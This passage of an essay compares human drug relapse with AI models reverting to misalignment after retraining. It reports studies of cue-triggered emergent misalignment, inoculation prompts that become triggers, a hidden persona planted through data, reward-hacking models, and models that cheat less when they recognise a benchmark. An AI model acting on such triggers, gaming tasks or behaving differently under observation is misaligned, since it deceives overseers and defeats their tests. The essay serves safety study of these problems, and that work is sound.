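The next experiment mixed insecure code with helpful chat. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the instruction to answer as a Python string produced misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1. Raising the share to 90% increased these rates to 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1 at every share of insecure code up to 90%.

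In GPT-4o, multiplying the share of insecure code by 4.5 made little difference to the average rate of misaligned answers with the cue. Diluting the insecure code mostly hid the misalignment and did little to weaken it. Some individual questions gave odd results. On a question that offers the model one wish, the rate of misaligned answers fell at some points as the share of insecure code rose. The researchers trained extra models to check this and concluded that it was not noise.

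Like Python strings, questions embedded in code for a web application raised the rate. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised it, but by less.

Both mixture experiments show that a model can learn a bad behaviour that depends on a cue, much as a rat can learn that one light means heroin is available and another means it is not. Neither experiment tested reversion, because nobody then tried to train the behaviour away.

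The result for the retrained GPT-4o does bear on that question, because the model received its 10,000 good examples after the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues describe its rate of 0.41% with the Python template as ten times the rate without it. That would be about ten misaligned answers in 2,400 with the template and one without. Elsewhere they give the rate without the template as 0.1%, which would be two or three answers, so the true ratio could be well below or above ten. The effect is more certain than its size, since they got consistent results with a different set of good examples and also found the effect in another company's model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

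Dubiński and colleagues discuss an Anthropic study in which more of the old behaviour returned. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

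This result matters more for developers than the 0.41% figure. The training was closer to what companies do, and the problem appeared in an ordinary kind of work, without a user having to add a strange template.

### Inoculation prompts that become triggers

Developers can also try to stop bad behaviour learned in training from spreading to other situations. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable. The idea is that a model that writes insecure code because it was told to is less likely to become malicious in general. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

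The original research on emergent misalignment included a dataset in which users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on it seemed fine. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 after the same training and also found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they presented the questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, even though the prompt said the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4o was barely affected, at 0.3%.

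Another experiment used a standard inoculation prompt, which told GPT-4.1 during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Repeating this instruction later unsurprisingly produced bad answers, but so did harmless instructions, such as one describing the model as "maximally truth-seeking". These harmless instructions did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

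One case involved a hidden persona. The training data contained about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models said they were Hitler 31% of the time when asked for their name in that format.

Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on this data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never showed the persona when the instruction was absent. When the researchers put the instruction back, nearly 100% of the answers named Hitler. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back at substantial rates. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models, but in others it brought the persona back as much as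 90% of the time.

The effect on general misalignment was much weaker. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without the instruction and 13% with it, compared with 11% for uninoculated models. A different inoculation prompt worked better. It suppressed the persona in every model, and only very similar wording revived it.

Dubiński and colleagues found two changes that seem to help. One is to train a model on its own answers instead of another model's. They tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time with the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's. It gave none with harmless or opposite versions of the prompt. The change also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

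The other change is to include the reasoning that led to each bad answer, which may make it clearer that the model is only following an instruction. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers with their reasoning left a rate of 3.1% under the exact prompt. The rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same answers, and 18.4% when the answers came from a model that had not reasoned.

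MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. Their models learned from their own attempts and reasoned throughout, which may help explain why inoculation did better there. But the tests behind that figure did not include the inoculation prompt, so they do not show what behaviour the prompt would have triggered.

### How the two effects differ

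After 20 days of extinction in a different setting, rats that returned to the original one pressed about as much as before extinction. The retrained GPT-4o, however, recovered only a small part of its earlier behaviour. With the Python template, a GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to 25.0% of questions, about 60 times the rate that remained after retraining. The effect of retraining on ordinary chat therefore largely carried over to a coding prompt that the good examples did not contain.

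Order also seems to matter more in models than in animals. Crombag and Shaham note that animals show renewal whether the two settings alternate or come one after the other. In GPT-4o, training on a mixture with 20% insecure code left a rate of 22.3% with the cue, while training on bad examples and then good ones left 0.41%. One possible reason is that a mixture rewards the model throughout training for telling the two kinds of example apart. The amounts of good and bad data also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of order.

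MacDiarmid's 70% result suggests that sequential retraining does not always work so well. That study used different models and a different type of training, and its agent tests were less like ordinary chat than a chat question with a Python template is. Any of these differences could explain why more of the behaviour returned.

The behaviour that returns also differs. The rats resumed pressing a lever, as they had learned to do. The fish-recipe model had learned to poison food, but its misaligned answers went well beyond recipes. A developer who searched only for the original bad behaviour could miss most of what a cue brings back.

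An old setting is also harder to define for a model than for a rat. Experimenters build the rats' two rooms and know exactly how they differ. For a model, the relevant feature can be a format, a subject or a few shared words. Even an instruction whose meaning reassures people can trigger the behaviour it forbids, because it resembles something in the training data.

### How many answers a test needs

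A rare behaviour can escape a test even when the tester has found the right cue. If each answer has a probability *p* of being misaligned, the chance that *n* answers are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Rate of misaligned answers | Where such a rate occurred | Answers needed |
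|---|---|---|
| 22.3% | GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code, with the Python template | 12 |
| 8.7% | GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes, bored on a fishing trip | 33 |
| 0.41% | Retrained GPT-4o, with the Python template | 730 |
| 0.041% | Retrained GPT-4o without the template, if the rate is a tenth as high | 7,300 |

A tester who finds the cue therefore needs about 6,600 fewer answers in the last case. The number needed also depends on which questions the tester asks. Two of the eight questions produced most of the misaligned answers behind the 0.41% average. If those two had produced all of them, in equal numbers, their rate would be about 1.6%, and about 180 answers to them would be enough. In that case, a tester who used only the other six questions would find no misaligned answers, however many they collected.

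One bad answer also doesn't show that the cue caused it. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between rates of 0.41% and 0.041%, a tester would need roughly 2,600 answers with the cue and as many without it. Grading errors make this harder. Testers usually have another model grade so many answers, and a grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would wrongly flag about seven in a set of 7,300. At a rate of 0.041%, only about three answers in that set would be misaligned.

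### Testing and retraining across settings

These results suggest that developers should start with the bad data rather than a standard list of test questions. They would list what distinguishes the bad examples from ordinary ones, such as subject, programming language, answer format, system instructions and tool use. They would then write two versions of each test question that differ in only one of these features, as Dubiński and colleagues did with their fishing questions. Some versions should reverse the meaning of an old instruction while keeping its wording.

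Researchers should also give the same prompts to a model that never had the bad training, because some prompts may provoke bad answers from any model. If only the retrained model does worse when the feature is present, the feature is probably a trigger. Testing features one at a time could still miss a trigger that works only when two features appear together.

This works only if developers know what the bad data was. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone without that knowledge could guess the cues or search through all the possibilities. They suggest making standard tests as broad as possible, though they are unsure this would be enough. Alternatively, they suggest using SURF, a tool that looks for unintended behaviour arising from the structure of a model's training data.

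The other remedy is to retrain in more than one setting. The evidence that this works in animals comes mainly from studies of fear. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment in which animals that underwent extinction in three places showed less fear in a new place than animals that underwent it in one.

Revised versions of the Rescorla-Wagner model can explain why extinguished fear returns in a new place. They give the place its own value, which adds to the cue's. Suppose the cue starts at 1 and the place of extinction at 0, and each trial without a shock lowers both equally until they add up to 0. The cue ends at 0.5 and the place at −0.5. The animal is calm there, but in a new place with a value of 0, half of the fear returns. Extinction in a second place would lower the cue to 0.25, and in a third to 0.125.

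Crombag and Shaham doubted this explanation for drug seeking, so the exact fractions should not be taken seriously. Still, it fits another result in the same paper, that extra shocks given without the cue during extinction reduce later renewal. In the model, these shocks stop the place from becoming a signal of safety, so the cue has to lose more of its own value.

For drugs, the evidence supports extinction in the original setting more directly than extinction in several settings. In *Dissociable effects of cocaine and yohimbine on impulsive action and relapse*, rats went through 17 extinction sessions in a neutral setting but sought cocaine again when they returned to the original one. Their responding then declined over 14 further sessions there. Khoo and colleagues similarly suggest that treatment based on exposure to drug cues might work better in the places where patients used drugs.

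Evidence from people is mixed. Exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear, works better when done in several settings, according to the paper on revised Rescorla-Wagner models. The equivalent for addiction exposes patients to drug cues without the drug, usually in a clinic. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues report that its long-term benefits have been limited, probably because what patients learn in the clinic does not carry over to other places. This limited carry-over is a reason to try more settings, but it does not show that doing so prevents relapse.

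Varied retraining is much easier to arrange for a model than for a person, since a developer can rewrite thousands of examples in different formats. It plausibly helps because training spreads each correction across whatever features of the example are active. If every good example is an ordinary chat, the model's good behaviour may become partly tied to that format, and varying the format makes it a less useful cue.

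Dubiński and colleagues did not test this remedy, but their materials would make it easy to test. A developer could retrain three copies of the GPT-4o trained on insecure code, each on 10,000 good examples. The first copy's examples would all be ordinary chat, the second's would also include good answers in the Python template, and the third's would use many formats but never that template. If the second copy improved with the template but not with web-application code, it would have learned to behave well only in the formats it was retrained on. If the third improved with the template, varied retraining would also help with a cue the developer had not thought of.

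## Who controls the settings after treatment or release

Renewal requires a return to the old setting, so keeping the patient or the model away from that setting is one way to prevent it. The United States did this on a large scale, without planning to, when it brought its soldiers home from Vietnam. Many had become addicted to heroin there, but few became addicted again.

### The soldiers who came home

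In 1971 two members of Congress warned that 10–15% of servicemen in Vietnam were addicted to heroin. President Nixon's government began testing soldiers' urine for opiates before they flew home. Anyone who tested positive had to detoxify first, which delayed his return by two weeks. The government also asked Lee Robins, who had studied drug use among young Americans, to find out what happened to the men afterwards.

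According to *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016), Robins and her colleagues took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive that month. They interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months after their return and obtained urine samples from 92%. The urine results generally matched what the men said.

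In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam. About 20% had used it enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. After their return, 10% used heroin at least once, but just under 1% became addicted again. Three years after Vietnam, 2% were addicted, and 5% had been at some point since coming home.

These are percentages of all the veterans. Among those who had been addicted in Vietnam, about 5% were addicted again within the first year. An essay on Points, a blog about the history of drugs, gives the same figure and a three-year rate of 12%.

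Studies of civilians had found that more than 90% of treated heroin users went back to the drug within a year. That figure seems to count any return to use, while the 5% for veterans counts renewed addiction, so the two are not comparable. If every veteran who used heroin after returning home had been addicted in Vietnam, then 10 out of every 20 addicted men, or half, went back to using it. The fairer comparison is therefore at most 50% of addicted veterans with more than 90% of treated civilians, which is still a large difference.

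### Place, price or the men themselves

The essay on Points argues that the change of environment "undoubtedly played a role" because it took the soldiers away from the cues they associated with heroin. This fits the research on renewal. The soldiers had learned to use heroin in Vietnam and did not go back, while civilian patients usually went home to the places where they had used it.

Hall and Weier put more weight on price, purity, supply and social disapproval. In Vietnam, a day's supply of nearly pure heroin cost about $6, and most users smoked it; only 9% had injected. In the United States, a bag cost $20 and was about 10% pure, so injecting was the most efficient way to use it. Most veterans said heroin was easy to get where they lived. They said they avoided it mainly because they feared addiction, illness and arrest, and because friends and family strongly disapproved.

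The men's use of other drugs also suggests that place was not the whole explanation. They kept using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at similar rates after the war, although they had left the same surroundings.

The veterans' drinking looks more like renewal than their heroin use does. About one in four had been heavy drinkers with symptoms before Vietnam, and one in six were while there. After three years at home, alcohol abuse was a major problem for more than a third. But the army had allowed enlisted men to drink only beer, so easier access to alcohol could explain this pattern just as well as the return to old surroundings could.

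The soldiers also differed from civilian patients before they went home. The war exposed a broad group of 19- and 20-year-olds to heroin, whereas users in the United States were more often young, poor and badly educated people from large cities. Most of the soldiers used heroin for less than a year, and not every day. Those who became addicted again had typically used opiates before the war and injected heroin during it.

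*Predictors of Relapse after Inpatient Opioid Detoxification during 1-Year Follow-Up* reports that, among patients in India, those who relapsed had used larger amounts for longer and had injected more often than those who did not. A group made up mostly of short-term opioid smokers should therefore do better than typical civilian patients, even without a change of place.

The few re-addicted veterans who sought treatment relapsed as often as civilians treated at the federal hospital in Lexington, Kentucky. *The impact of Vietnam service on heroin-addicted veterans* also found that addicted veterans had much the same course of treatment over five years whether or not they had served in Vietnam. Having learned to use heroin abroad no longer seemed to protect men once they were addicted at home.

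Robins's studies show that most people can recover from heroin addiction after a large enough change in their lives. They cannot show how much of this was due to place, because the drug's price and purity, the people around the men and the danger they faced all changed when they flew home from Vietnam. To isolate the effect of place, researchers would have had to send some of the men back, which is the step that produces renewal in rats.

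### Returning from prison or residential care

People who leave residential treatment usually return home. The Irish patients who relapsed within days of returning are one example. Older American results were also poor. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* reports that in 1943, only 13% of voluntary patients were abstinent six months after leaving Lexington, compared with 27% of patients whom a court had sent there as a condition of probation and 31% of those on parole (supervised release from prison).

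Parole controls a patient's surroundings more than ordinary treatment does, because a parole officer can restrict where the patient lives and threaten prison for drug use. This may explain why parole patients had better results. But most voluntary patients left Lexington before finishing treatment, so parole patients may have done better because they had more treatment. Even with supervision, fewer than a third were abstinent after six months.

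A later program added community care after discharge, but about 14% of its patients were abstinent at six months, hardly more than the rate among the 1943 volunteers. Helping people in their old surroundings did not prevent relapse as well as a change of surroundings seemed to for the soldiers.

Long-term results are more encouraging. In an Australian study, *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, the share of participants who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% to 24.4% over 18–20 years. Those who had started residential rehabilitation had 1.64 times the odds of being abstinent, while those who had been through detoxification had 1.54 times the odds of using. Neither result isolates the effect of surroundings, because people who choose months of rehabilitation may be more determined to stop, and people often enter detoxification because they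 are using.

*Changes in opiate and stimulant use through 10 years* reports a similar decline in another group of patients. Heroin use fell from 62% at the start of treatment to 30% a year later and 16% after ten years. Not everyone who goes home relapses, then, although it is unclear how many of these patients avoided their old surroundings.

### Who writes a model's context

A model's surroundings while it answers consist entirely of text and other input, which several parties supply. The developer can put standing instructions at the start. A business that builds a product on the model adds its own, for example that the model should discuss only hotel bookings. The user writes messages and attaches files. If the model works as an agent, it also reads web pages, emails and the output of other software, and may retrieve stored notes.

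A developer that runs the model on its own computers has powers that no clinician has over a patient's life. It can add the same instruction to every conversation, block a message before the model receives it, or end a session. If a format brings back an old behaviour, the developer can filter it out for every user the same day. A doctor who learns that a certain street corner is dangerous for a patient can only advise the patient to avoid it.

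These powers shrink as other people gain control of the weights or the context.

| How people use the model | Who can change the weights | Who writes the context | What the developer can do about a reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chat service | Developer | Developer and user | Change the instructions, end sessions or replace the model |
| A business's product on the developer's service | Developer | Business and user, sometimes also the developer | End sessions or replace the model |
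| A version fine-tuned by a customer on that service | Developer and customer | Customer and user | Withdraw the version |
| An agent connected to a user's accounts | Developer | User, and anyone whose messages or pages the agent reads | Stop the agent or replace the model |
| A downloaded copy | Anyone who has one | Whoever runs it, and their users | Publish a corrected version, which nobody has to install |

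Customers can undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, even if they mean well. A developer can screen their examples for harmful material, but in Guo and colleagues' experiment, 100 harmless examples made a model comply with most of the harmful requests it had learned to refuse. To catch this, the developer would have to retest each customer's version with prompts like the ones that customer will use.

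### Downloaded weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall them. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reported for The Record in November on a congressional investigation into American companies that use such models from China. The investigators gave Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, as examples. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize.

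IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with the developers and had paid them nothing.

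A developer in this position may not know who its users are or what they put in the context. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. It also reports that anyone can strip the safeguards from one recent Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committee is concerned about dependence on China, but an American company that publishes weights loses control in the same way.

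After a model is downloaded, whoever runs the copy controls it. A company can give its copy a narrow job, fix the instructions and keep the same version for years, which is more control than it would have over a model on someone else's service. But the company usually doesn't know the model's history, so it may not know that any of the training data was bad, let alone which triggers to look for. Replacing the model can also be slow. DoorDash estimated that one model embedded in a larger system would take six months to replace.

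### Agents connected to users' accounts

A developer can keep an agent's weights and still lose control of much of its context. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported for Fortune in December that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Depending on which accounts the user connects, Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a request each time. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, notes that both Dots and Muse can also use logins and calendars.

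The journalist Casey Newton tested a Dot that he named Kicker. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Kicker turned down a radio interview that clashed with Newton's schedule and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also found a lease, searched city websites and checked budget documents to help fill in an insurance broker's form. The broker, the bookkeeper and the staff who wrote the city's web pages all contributed to Kicker's context, and none of them had any reason to think about how OpenAI had trained it.

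Developers test whether outsiders can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every such test it includes. But a cue for reversion doesn't have to be an instruction or come from an attacker. If a bookkeeper's attachment contained something like the Python template, it would fall outside what a filter for malicious instructions is designed to stop.

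The model behind an agent can also change from task to task. Forlini reports that OpenAI now sends some of the Dots' tasks to models that need less computing power. A developer that corrects a behaviour in one model therefore has to check every other model that might receive the same task.

### Models that recognize a test

Developers rely on controlled tests to decide whether a correction has worked. These tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

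In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, such as coding sessions and chats that users had made public. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

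The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The exact numbers depend on which real conversations are used, because all the models rated some writing styles as more test-like than others. Li and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests when asked, not whether they notice them unprompted or act on it.

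Models' answers rarely mention a test, even when the models have detected one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary use in all six models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers on a test of honesty contained no sign of this awareness. The strength of the internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model has failed to detect a test just because its answers never mention one.

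The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum author peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the top of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

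Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated on most of the other tempting tasks, but it cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. A developer who used only the tempting tasks would have greatly overestimated the model's honesty. The experiments took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Anthropic's audits look for cases where a model's internal activity suggests both that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 met this threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody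 will get hurt.

Other results suggest a smaller problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which changing a model's awareness of a test affected its behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

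A patient's good conduct in a clinic is similarly ambiguous. The clinic has few drugs and few reminders of them, so the patient may not be tempted. The patient also knows that the staff are watching and may behave differently because of it. Jerome Jaffe, who set up the urine tests in Vietnam, hoped that the threat of a two-week delay in going home would make soldiers stop using drugs before they left. A clean sample showed that a soldier could stop for long enough to pass the test.

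A retrained model can likewise behave well in a test without intending to deceive. If its good examples resemble test questions, the retraining may have tied the good behaviour to features of tests, just as training on insecure code can tie bad behaviour to Python strings. The remedy is to vary the retraining and use more realistic prompts. If the model instead behaves differently because it recognizes tests, realistic prompts help only until it learns to recognize those too.

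Developers can remove the signs of a test from a prompt or change the model's internal activity directly, which gives them an advantage over clinicians, who cannot make patients forget that they are in a clinic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

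None of these studies tested a model for reversion after researchers had retrained it to drop a behaviour. The models in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, which stayed partly misaligned in agent tests, would be good candidates. Researchers could run the same agent tasks with and without a line identifying the tasks as a benchmark. If the misalignment fell sharply with the line, ordinary tests would be underestimating how much remained.

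### Controlling settings or correcting the model

A developer can keep a retrained model away from the settings that bring back its old behaviour, or try to make the correction hold in all of them. Controlling the settings is quicker and cheaper when one company runs the model, knows what it once learned and gives it a narrow job. The company can also respond fast when somebody finds a new setting that triggers the old behaviour. But this approach depends on knowing the triggers, and the developer loses control of the settings when a customer connects the model to an inbox or downloads the weights.

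Making the correction hold everywhere takes more work, because the developer has to vary the retraining and then search for contexts where it fails. No set of tests can cover every context. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limits to its assessment: evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

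For a model on the developer's own service, it makes sense to both retrain the model and add safeguards around it, as long as the developer tests the two separately. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it normally has, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison. A test with the safeguards on could have hidden this, and anyone who obtained only the weights would have the model without those safeguards.

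Developers have much less choice once they publish a model's weights, because their control ends with the first download. The correction has to hold without filters or fixed instructions, and the developer has to confirm this before release. If a retrained model passes tests only with those protections on, the developer should keep its weights private.

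## How a small exposure or a first slip leads to more

Some slips will get past any correction or filter, so a developer also needs to know whether one slip makes the next more likely. In people it often seems to. Kirchner (2008) estimates in *Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation* that 85–95% of smokers who lapse eventually relapse, although many recover for at least the length of a trial. Some theories attribute this to the drug's effect on the brain, others to how people react to having slipped. A model takes no drug, but its earlier answers stay in its context.

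### What a small dose does

Drug-primed reinstatement is reinstatement caused by a small dose of the drug. Harriet de Wit and Jane Stewart showed it with cocaine in rats.

In *Lapse-induced Surges in Craving Influence Relapse in Adult Smokers*, Shadel, Martino and colleagues (2011) studied 63 people who had just quit smoking. After 48 hours without cigarettes, the researchers randomly assigned each person to spend half an hour either smoking two cigarettes of a favourite brand or waiting without smoking. They then followed everyone for 14 days and counted seven consecutive days of smoking as a relapse.

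The people who had smoked the two cigarettes relapsed sooner. On any given day, those who had not yet relapsed were about 2.1 times as likely to relapse as those in the other group who had not yet relapsed. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 4.35. Surges in craving explained part of the effect.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a study of natural lapses, because people who lapse on their own may already be close to relapse. But the comparison group smoked nothing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of nicotine from the effects of the taste, the smell and the act of smoking.

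Researchers disagree about why a dose would have this effect. Stewart, de Wit and a colleague suggested that the pleasure of a dose creates an appetite for more. Relief of withdrawal and sensitized "wanting" are other possible explanations. *Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction* proposes that an ex-smoker's brain has adapted to keep craving down without nicotine. In this account, a cigarette pushes craving down further, and the brain compensates by undoing those adaptations. Once the nicotine wears off, craving rebounds and may be nearly as strong as when the person first quit. Shadel's result fits this explanation, but his smokers had abstained for only two days, so it is weak evidence about people who have abstained for years.

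### What a person makes of a slip

The psychologist Alan Marlatt put more weight on how people interpret a lapse. Marlatt and Witkiewitz (2005), in *Relapse Prevention for Alcohol and Drug Problems*, describe an abstinence violation effect, in which someone who breaks their own rule feels guilt, self-blame and a loss of control. Relapse is supposed to be most likely when the person blames something internal, far-reaching and uncontrollable, such as a lack of willpower. Someone who sees the lapse as a mistake to learn from should be more likely to recover.

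Marlatt and Witkiewitz cite studies of drinkers, smokers, dieters and marijuana users that support the violation effect. They also cite a meta-analysis of 26 studies, which found that treatment based on Marlatt's approach reduced substance use. But that treatment teaches people to cope with risky situations as well as to think differently about lapses, so its success doesn't show that the violation effect causes relapse.

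Kirchner points out that many of the smoking studies asked people about a lapse long after it happened. Someone who has since relapsed may remember feeling guilty and weak because of how things turned out. To avoid this, *The Abstinence Violation Effect Following Smoking Lapses and Temptations*, by Shiffman, Hickcox and colleagues, used reactions that smokers recorded on palmtop computers within minutes. The 105 people who had lapsed felt guilty and discouraged, and their confidence fell.

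It is unclear whether people's feelings after a first lapse lead to relapse. *Progression from a smoking lapse to relapse* (1996) followed 133 people for three months and found that confidence, blame and mood after the first lapse generally did not predict relapse. However, people who felt like giving up their attempt to quit lapsed again sooner. The amount people smoked in the first lapse made no difference, which doesn't fit well with a simple theory that a larger dose primes people to use more.

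Kirchner used diary entries from 203 smokers to study later lapses as well as the first. Reactions to the first lapse did not predict who eventually relapsed, but people who felt more confident after the first lapse had longer gaps between later ones. Progression was slightly faster when mood worsened from one lapse to the next. Self-blame and rising guilt were associated with slightly slower progression, the opposite of what Marlatt's theory predicts.

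The evidence therefore supports a role for confidence and giving up more strongly than a role for shame. Shadel's experiment also fits the violation effect poorly. The researchers had told the smokers to smoke, which gave them an obvious external reason for their lapse, yet they still relapsed faster.

### How earlier text primes a model

Training on ordinary text teaches a model to produce likely continuations, and the most likely continuation of a page full of mistakes may be another mistake.

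*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a deliberately simple task. Models were given a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the initial group, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time.

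Longer text alone can make a model less accurate. To isolate the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

The models' accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also did worse when it contained errors. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

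Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed the reasoning from previous turns. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the task right, may also have weakened its tendency to continue whatever is in the context.

Reasoning may not protect models on every task. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini using a limited amount of reasoning. They gave the models geometry problems after inserting wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had already given them. Accuracy fell in all three, by an average of 37%. These results may differ from Sinha's because Nam's models saw a wrong answer to the same problem they had to solve, while each turn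 of Sinha's task used a new word.

Models usually became less accurate as the number of earlier mistakes increased. In three small open models, one earlier mistake reduced accuracy by 10–42% across six sets of multiple-choice questions, and five reduced it by 24–62%. The models often copied the mistake. On difficult science questions with four options, 45% of Gemma-2-2B's wrong answers matched the inserted wrong answer after it appeared twice, and 94% did after it appeared five times. Random wrong choices would have matched about a third of the time. Doing well on a question without the inserted mistake gave a model little protection.

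Correct or harmless examples also make a model's answers less varied. When Nam and colleagues put five copies of one of Gemini's own answers in the context, the average number of different answers in 50 attempts at each user question fell from 49 to 8. This reflects a general tendency to repeat what is in the context, which does harm when that content is bad.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work by Afonin and colleagues, who report that narrow bad examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned without any fine-tuning. An old bad answer left in a retrained model's context could therefore encourage bad answers on other subjects, as well as copies of the old one.

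### How quickly slips could multiply

An example with invented numbers shows when this feedback matters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step of a 20-step task. In one version the rate stays at 1%, while in the other each error doubles the rate for all later steps because it stays in the context. The rate is then 2% after one error, 4% after two, and so on.

| Outcome | Constant 1% rate | Rate doubles after each error |
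|---|---|---|
| No errors in 20 steps | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Two or more errors in 20 steps | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Three or more errors in 20 steps | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Five or more errors in 100 steps | 0.3% | 20% |

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error at each step of a task. Compare this with a version in which each error doubles the chance of error at later steps. Both versions have the same chance of finishing 20 steps without an error (0.99²⁰, or about 82%), because they differ only after the first error. The average number of errors over 20 steps rises only from 0.20 to about 0.22. But if the first step goes wrong, the chance of at least one more error in the remaining 19 rises from 17% to 32%. Over 100 steps, the doubling makes five or more errors about 60 times as likely.

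A test that puts each question in a new conversation measures only the starting rate, so it would give both versions the same score. To tell them apart, a tester has to insert an error and measure what follows.

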